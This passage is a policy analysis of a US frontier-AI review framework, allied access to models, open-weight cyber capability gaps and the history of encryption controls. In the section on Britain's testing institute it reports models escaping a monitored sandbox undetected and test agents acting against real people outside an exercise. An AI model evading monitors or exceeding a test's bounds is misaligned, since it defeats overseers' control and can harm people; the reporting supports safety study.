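The order makes choosing partners a joint task. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need the government's approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* connects the change to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. The order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but does not give it the task of deciding who may use a model.

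A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That could be true even if CNBC's report was accurate, since the report was mainly about partner lists. The denial is harder to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale only after the administration approved it. Anthropic's published terms show that by October the government was helping the company review every application for its highest tier, which supports part of CNBC's account.

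Partner status is valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that it may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that partners might have to disclose sensitive information to the government and agree to ongoing collaboration.

The government thus gains bargaining power over companies that do not build AI. A bank that wanted early access in April had to satisfy only Anthropic or OpenAI. If the government approves the list, the bank must also satisfy Washington, perhaps while it is negotiating with the Treasury about something else. AI companies lose some of their freedom to reward favoured customers with early access.

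Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives a more alarming example in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Conner does not allege that this has happened, but the example is a fair test of the current rules because under them neither the Democrats nor voters would have a reliable way to find out.

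### From the framework to the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It left open whether these steps could later become law, and Amodei said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

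On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael among its members. Michael wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic, at least, has grounds to doubt that the task force will treat all companies alike.

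The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its 120-day period ends around the middle of February 2027. The task force is concentrating on what it can do under current law (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*). That law includes the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June, which affects how voluntary companies' cooperation is.

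By 13 October the administration had still not released the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Later releases only partly resolve these questions. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, Google released its Gemini 4 models during the autumn, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which of these models the NSA director designated, or how long the government had each one. Google at first opened its Gemini 4 Carbon model only to selected users, which resembles the partner stage in the order, but companies were staging releases long before 2026. The evidence on foreign governments is better. Britain's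 AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the framework evidently does not exclude every ally.

### What a 30-day hold costs

The length of a review matters for a company that releases models as often as Google does. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November, or roughly one every 16 days. If all four were covered and the government held each for the full 30 days, some of the reviews would overlap.

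If Google could put several models through review at once, it would still release as many models in a year, but each would reach customers a month late. About two finished models would be waiting at any moment (30 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.9), so Google would always be selling a model about two versions behind its best. If each new version added a hypothetical $5 million a day in sales over the one before, the holds would cost nearly $10 million a day for as long as they continued. If Google instead had to finish one review before starting the next, releases that took seven weeks would need at least 120 days, or about 17 weeks.

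The burden is probably smaller in practice. Some of Google's models are small and cheap and may fall below the threshold, and a company can use part of the wait for its own safety tests. The wait was also shorter in the only case with known dates, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from restricted preview to general release in 13 days.

The hold also costs less if every leading company faces the same one, because none of them loses customers to the others. Companies that the framework doesn't cover gain an advantage. "Up to 30 days" would let officials finish one company's review in a week and another's in a month. That difference would be worth a lot of money to companies that release models this quickly. Neither the order nor the reports about the framework explain how officials would set the length.

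### Whether the framework protects the leading companies

The usual argument is that secret rules help the companies that have read them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. In a letter to Trump, the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant for it.

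A company that has not seen the framework cannot plan for it. The only sure way to learn whether a model is covered is to approach the government, which is harder for a developer without contacts in Washington. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, by hightechir, makes the point about approaching the government as part of its argument that the process was never likely to stay voluntary.

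Partner status could then become a selling point. A hospital choosing between two equally good models may prefer the one the government has reviewed, even if the review covered only cyberattacks and is little evidence of the quality of the model's medical answers. According to Nolan, some open-weight developers worry about this. They were also unsure whether they could submit a model.

The framework places its burdens on the leading companies. Companies with weaker models face no hold, and many will probably stay outside the process altogether. A 30-day hold would use up a twelfth to a sixth of the 6-to-12-month lead that Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to have. Open-weight developers gain the most from this, because they can publish a model the day it is ready. In July Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent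 benchmark. David Sacks complained that the United States would lose the AI race if it got bogged down in rules that others ignored.

The two effects mostly fall on different companies:

| Developer | Delay | Secrecy and status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed, already at the frontier | Up to 30 days per covered model, then a partner stage | Has seen the framework and can advertise a reviewed model |
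| Closed, reaching the frontier for the first time | The same, with fewer other products to sell meanwhile | May not have seen the framework or know the threshold |
| Closed, behind the frontier | None | Has no review to advertise |
| Open-weight | None | Has no review to advertise and may not be able to ask for one |

The framework is therefore most likely to entrench the leaders against a closed newcomer that has just caught up with them. It may weaken their position against open-weight competitors, unless large customers start to insist on reviewed models. Few closed newcomers reach the frontier, mainly because frontier models cost so much to build, so the framework has probably not kept many out so far. A hold would harm a company with one product more than it would harm Google, which has many other products to sell.

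The evidence on access is mixed. In May, CAISI expanded its testing agreements from two developers to five, but the three additions were Google, Microsoft and xAI, all established companies. Nobody outside the process can yet tell whether a small company with an equally good model could get the same status, or how soon.

### Voluntary in name

Several critics think that licensing is now mandatory in practice, despite the order's disclaimer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order was from the start "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner's left-leaning think tank reached much the same conclusion, based on the Fable 5 shutdown and the restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which both came within a month of the order's promise not to require licences. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute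 told Nolan that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

The order imposes no penalty on a company that releases a model without a review, but doing so is riskier because the government could issue another export directive. That threat is still weaker than a law requiring a licence, since the first directive also hurt the government and a second might not survive in court.

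There is still a decent case for the voluntary approach. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and a voluntary process could start within 60 days. The companies may also prefer it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, expected them to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", as hightechir notes. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the restrictions as neither "Machiavellian nor malicious" and attributes them to companies' separate decisions and rushed officials. That seems right about the summer of 2026, when the administration went from rejecting licences to approving customers in less than a month. But a hurried arrangement can last for years, and later officials may use it differently.

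### Secret tests and secret rules

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". The White House has good reasons to keep some of the framework secret, but not all of it. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. The NSA might also base its tests on hacking methods that it uses and doesn't want to reveal. The letter's signatories accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

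None of this is a reason to keep secret the exemption for open models, the length of reviews or how to become a partner. NOAA already publishes the rule it uses to sort imaging satellites into licence tiers, even though the reasons for a particular limit may involve military secrets. Publishing the rules would also help the government, because developers could prepare for reviews and would have less reason to suspect favouritism.

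As reported, the framework also lacks the published criteria and the recourse for those denied access that Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI wanted from any system of tiers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. The criticisms overlap partly because Conner's think tank and R Street both signed the September letter. But those two disagree about most other questions of regulation, so their agreement on this one makes the complaint harder to dismiss as partisan.

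### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to publish the framework and keep only the tests classified. The letter's signatories asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operating details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued in early September to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the document, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). It also wants the government to disclose the legal authority behind the framework. Publication would help newcomers understand the rules, but they would still have to guess where the threshold lay.

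Other proposals would change who decides. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI. Conner would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but only with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. His plan would make explicit a power that the government now exercises indirectly, which some companies may dislike. In exchange, they would get deadlines and court review, neither of which Anthropic had in June when it settled after 18 days.

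Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in July. A podcast discussion published by Lawfare compares it to FINRA, a private body that is funded by American stockbrokers and regulates them under government supervision. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may let industry leaders set up such a self-regulatory organisation. He knows the model well from having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA.

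A standards body could hire specialists at salaries the government cannot pay, and it would put some distance between the president and the review of models. The *Lawfare* discussion raises the problem of trust, especially among allies who may not accept an industry-funded American body as an international judge. Newcomers might also object if the six companies that signed the September accord wrote the standards, because they would have to meet rules designed by the companies they were trying to displace. The accord's external audits have a related weakness, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

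Independent assessors would help newcomers more if any developer could hire one, if the assessors worked to published standards, and if the government had to accept or reject their findings by a fixed date. SpaceX benefited from something similar when the Air Force published its certification guide for new launch companies.

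## Allied governments without a frontier developer

A government whose country has no frontier developer can use the strongest models only if a foreign company is willing to sell access and that company's own government allows it. Users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, when the American export directive led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone. Ukraine had a similar experience with satellite images a year earlier. Allies still have things that the companies or Washington want. Britain offers skilled testing, the European Union controls access to a large market, and the United Arab Emirates has money and room for data centres.

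### The cost of a second gatekeeper

In the earlier bargaining example, a model was worth 100 to a government that had an alternative worth 50. The government and the company split a gain of 20, and the price was 40. Now suppose the buyer is an ally and Washington must also consent. If all three split the gain equally, each gets about 6.7, and the ally gives up about 43 in total, partly in money to the company and partly in a concession to Washington, such as a limit on the ally's dealings with China.

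If the ally's alternative is worth only 10, the ally, the company and Washington share a gain of 60, and the ally gives up 70, compared with 60 if it negotiated only with the company. Needing Washington's consent therefore leaves the ally about 3 worse off when its alternative is good and 10 worse off when it is poor.

Washington could not refuse access without hurting itself, because American companies would lose sales to foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue. The June directive showed that officials will sometimes accept that loss.

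### The dependence argument

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, give the fullest account of the problem. They cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, showing that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked foundation models all came from those two countries.

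They argue that this is more dangerous than relying on an ordinary foreign supplier. The June directive took effect faster than any government could have bought a replacement. Washington then restored access selectively, which means it could ask for something in return for access. Attackers keep tools that are nearly as good, because they can download open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent in 2025 to target roughly thirty organisations, and the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A country that loses access could therefore face such attacks without equally good tools to defend itself.

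Almost none of these governments could build a rival model at home. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend it will pass a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build something like last year's model, but it won't catch up with the frontier that way.

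National AI programmes often replace one foreign dependence with another. About 70% of the projects in the think tank's index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips.

### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several protections at once, on the assumption that any one of them may fail.

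The diplomatic part is a standing guarantee of access, like the agreements countries make about energy supplies. It would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some remedy if supply stops. Governments should also have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries.

The technical part is the ability to run a capable model on computers within the country. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which a small country can afford. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to practise switching over and to store the weights themselves, because a foreign state can close a download site as easily as a paid service. Countries that can't afford this alone could share a regional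 supercomputer.

The United States has given its own national security agencies similar advice. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, tells them to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

The guarantee is probably the weakest part. A company cannot promise to supply a model if its government forbids it, though it can promise to fight the order. RUSI notes that Microsoft did this in 2025, when it told Europeans it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. A government can make a firmer promise, but its allies may not believe it. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

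### Objections to the argument

One objection is that controls on models cannot last, because open-weight models spread freely. Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this, but answer that controls fail slowly, and that losing access for even a year harms a country when models are improving quickly. Their answer depends on how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models, which has become easier to measure since they wrote.

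If AI's ability to attack computer networks levelled off, an old model would be good enough for longer. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier. Models have continued to improve since.

The strongest objection may be that the June 2026 shutdown was an aberration that ended within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski think governments tend to reuse powers they have tried once, and point to Washington's new role in approving customers, though they admit they are generalising from a single case. But a country can want some protection against another shutdown without thinking one likely, particularly when a basic fallback costs less than a warship.

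They also caution that most successful attacks still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords, so a poor country almost certainly gets more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

### Britain's testing institute

Britain has strong AI researchers but no frontier laboratory of its own, since Google's parent company owns DeepMind, which was founded in London. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science ministry, has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute has also expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

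AISI relies on companies' consent. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it offered developers its expertise and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Companies get skilled testing from an organisation that works with Britain's cyber agency but cannot fine them.

AISI's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows what allied governments get from access to frontier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on tests of models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared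 with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a version with its safeguards turned off. AISI also tested a newer model, code-named DERWENT, whose developer it did not name.

The arrangement continued after a serious accident. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people outside the exercise. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most testing by 1 October. Several companies had similar accidents in 2026, which may have made them more forgiving of AISI's.

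British officials can use early testing to see how well their fallbacks compare, but it did not prevent British users from losing access to Fable 5 in June. British officials also learn some things from Washington, such as the encryption findings of December 2026, but that depends on an older intelligence relationship.

Britain has also committed £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. A year after announcing the plan, it had increased capacity from about 2 to 21 exaflops. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A consortium of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model that it planned to release in late 2026. RUSI reported in June that a coalition including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK would design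 a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Computing power on the scale of Isambard-AI seems unlikely to produce a frontier model, but a weaker one could still suit a defence company that cannot send its data abroad.

### Whether American rules let companies share models with allies

Executive Order 14409 does not say whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, or whether a company may show a model to a foreign tester during the American review. The framework is still secret, so outsiders can only infer the answers.

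AISI tested Mythos 5.2 early, so either the framework allows such sharing or the US government made an exception. It is unclear whether AISI got the model before, during or after any American review, or whether Anthropic had to ask permission. The June directive covered every foreign national, so as written it included AISI's staff. Britain's early access therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government, and an American official could end it without changing any published rule.

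### The European Union as regulator

The EU has legal powers over AI companies, while Britain relies on an informal understanding with them. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand information and documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

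Companies are wary of giving the AI Office more than they must, because anything it learns could support a case against them. According to RUSI, the EU's Code of Practice for these companies asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, so the term is open to dispute. AISI probably sees more, and sees it sooner, because a company can show it a problem without risking a fine.

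However, a company can stop cooperating with AISI whenever it likes, while one that refuses the AI Office risks a penalty or the loss of its European sales. The AI Office's powers also don't depend on Europe having a laboratory that interests companies or friendly relations with their executives.

The main limit of allied governments' regulatory powers is that they apply to the company and not to its government. The EU can order Anthropic to hand over documents about a model, but it can't make the US Commerce Department license the model for Europeans. Europe's size gives it more influence over American officials, who would have to weigh the loss of a large market. But that influence did not get European leaders into the negotiations in June, and French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

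One EU response is a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, with four or five large computing centres of about 100,000 chips each. SpaceX's largest site already has around 550,000 chips. European centres would use imported chips and pay roughly twice the American price for electricity, so they seem better suited to running and adapting models than to overtaking the companies that develop those models.

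### The Emirates' bargain

The United Arab Emirates chose to get closer to the supplier. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has an agreement with the United States for a data-centre campus that could draw five gigawatts, about a thousand times as much as Isambard-AI. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. These were foreign-policy concessions to the second gatekeeper in the bargaining example.

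The Emirates also publishes its own open-weight models, called Falcon. But its hardware, and much of the expertise behind it, is American. Washington would find it hard to take back chips already installed in the Gulf, although it could refuse to send more. Owning a data center also gives the Emirates no right to the models that run in it. For a small, rich country this may still be a sensible deal, since it gets far more computing power than it could have built alone. A larger country with more trade with China would give up more by accepting the same terms.

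### Testing the open-weight alternative

An ally's other option is an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Singapore's national programme has built on Qwen, a family of such models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another candidate is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and can take in about a million tokens at once.

The UK's AISI and CAISI, the American testing centre, assessed Kimi K3 together using two tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

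| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack.

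The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the table suggests. They could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 and based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which makes the rating less certain. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, something only closed models had done before, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

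### How far behind the open models are

AISI's broader comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It based the newer estimate on GLM-5.2 and a model from DeepSeek. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor using different tests.

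In the newest result, AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Moonshot launched the model in October and released its weights for anyone to download on 4 November, less than five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its first partners. AISI judges that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held", because closed models have also improved. Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), so an unrestricted version might have come closer to the best closed models.

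The lag is shorter on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. This method leaves out closed models that only approved partners can use, so it understates how far countries without privileged access trail those that have it.

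### What the gap lets suppliers demand

An ally will not give up more for a closed model than the difference in value between that model and the best one it can run itself. In the example, a country with an alternative worth 50 would give up at most 50, counting both money and conditions, for a model worth 100. If a better open-weight model raises the alternative to 65, the limit falls to 35. The company needs 30 of that to cover its costs and the value of its other opportunities, which leaves only 5 for the company, the ally and Washington to divide. If the alternative is worth more than 70, no deal is possible and the ally uses the open model.

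For ordinary office work, many countries may already be near that point. Few ministries need better report summaries than the best model of three months ago could write. Prices are consistent with this, though American companies also compete with one another on price. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American laboratories were "clearly worried" and would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

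Cyber defence is different because the ally's opponents may have newer models. If the ally's tools lag by five months, an attacker with a stolen or jailbroken closed model could use that time to find flaws that those tools would miss. Suppliers can therefore ask the most for the cyber models that they already restrict most tightly, and Washington also has the most power over allies' access to these models.

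Open-weight models also don't relieve the shortage of chips. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, so a country with the weights still needs hardware, and the best hardware is American. The United Arab Emirates could have downloaded a good model for free but would still have needed the US government's permission to build its campus. Open-weight models therefore weaken the AI companies' position more than the US government's.

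### Who could take the alternative away

China and the United States could both make Chinese models a worse alternative for allies. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, perhaps after someone used one against it. Chinese developers may also fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month gap as American controls on chips and distillation tighten. Chinese models would be much less useful to allies at nine months behind than at three.

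In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and recommended setting rules with allies. After reports in July that the US government might restrict these models, a group representing 179 founders and companies had already protested, as had a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. If the US made avoiding Chinese models a condition of access to American ones, an ally could have to give up its fallback to keep its main supply.

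Amazon's Ergo is a partial solution, since an ally could adopt it without offending Washington. However, it is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the US government could restrict its successors. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can delete a copy of either model that an ally has already stored, but the copy would become less useful each time attackers obtained a new model.

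## Cryptography from the 1970s to December 2026

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Universities and companies then took up the subject, and the US government tried for about 25 years to keep the strongest products out of foreign hands. It largely gave up in 2000. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Officially, at least, the US government learned of them from the companies.

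### The Data Encryption Standard

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try. Key length is therefore a rough measure of strength, as long as nobody knows a shortcut.

In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) adopted an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the National Security Agency. IBM's earlier cipher had used a 128-bit key, but DES used only 56 bits. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that the shorter key was enough. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman disagreed, and estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Governments were the most likely to build a machine that expensive.

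Critics also wrongly suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables that DES uses to scramble data. In 1990 two Israeli researchers published a general technique for attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM then revealed that his team had known the technique since 1974, had designed the tables to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. IBM had thus shared a major discovery about codes with the US government and kept it from everyone else for about 16 years.

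### Weak keys for export

American law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 software companies could get quick approval if they limited keys to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 65,536 times fewer than a DES key. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used spare computing power at a research institute to break a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

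A software company could maintain a strong and a weak version of its product or sell the weak one to everyone. Netscape offered 128-bit encryption in North America and 40-bit encryption elsewhere, so customers outside North America could see that they were getting the worse product. In 1996, Lotus adopted a compromise for the export version of its Notes software. This version used 64-bit keys but sent 24 bits of each key in a form that only the NSA could read, so the NSA had to guess only 40 bits while everyone else had to guess 64. The arrangement caused an outcry in 1997 in Sweden, where members of parliament were among the users.

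Weak export-grade encryption remained available after the rules that led to it ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it, because many websites still accepted it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to let the public have strong encryption if the government could get the keys. The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls with an 80-bit key and a secret algorithm designed by the NSA. Each chip also had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves, decrypt the block and listen. To stop callers from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not work without a correct checksum, a number used to confirm that data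 is intact.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found in 1994 that the checksum was only 16 bits long. A caller could generate random blocks until one passed, which took an average of 65,536 attempts, or about 42 minutes. The receiving chip would accept the fake block, so the caller could still use the government's strong encryption, but investigators would find no usable key in the block.

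Blaze's finding was embarrassing, but the project would probably have failed anyway. Few people wanted to pay for a phone that their own government could tap, and foreign buyers had even less reason to buy one. The Justice Department was the only significant customer, and the chip was effectively abandoned by 1996.

### Why the controls collapsed

Researchers outside government kept catching up with government agencies. In the early 1970s, British intelligence mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but their government kept it secret until 1997. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with RSA, which is still in wide use. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that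 found a DES key in 56 hours.

Foreign companies filled the gap that the export rules left, as they later did with satellite images. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption for customers everywhere, so the software industry had a large financial reason to lobby against the rules.

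The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley when the dispute began, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that licensing such code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a decision.

Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and people could post source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition and commercial demand probably did more to bring about the change than the lawsuits, since no final judgment required it. That October, NIST chose a Belgian design to replace DES.

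### The lattice results of 30 November

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that protect most internet connections. Nobody has built one, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them if someone does. NIST therefore published replacements in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on mathematical structures called lattices.

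Anthropic had already published some cryptographic findings that summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and had improved attacks on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither finding affected systems in use.

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, two weeks after giving them to several outside cryptographers. Their panel's verdict, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared the same day. The main result is an attack that would need a large quantum computer. The panel found that, against the current NIST standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far from feasible. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would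 need far more than 2^1000 operations, a 302-digit number.

The panel still took the result seriously because it means that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed, and because the panel expects others to improve the attack. But Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results support less structured lattices. The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and standardising more alternatives.

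### The warnings of December

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". It was at first unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice results (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). New purchases for national security systems were already required to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

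Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice that night. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

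Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

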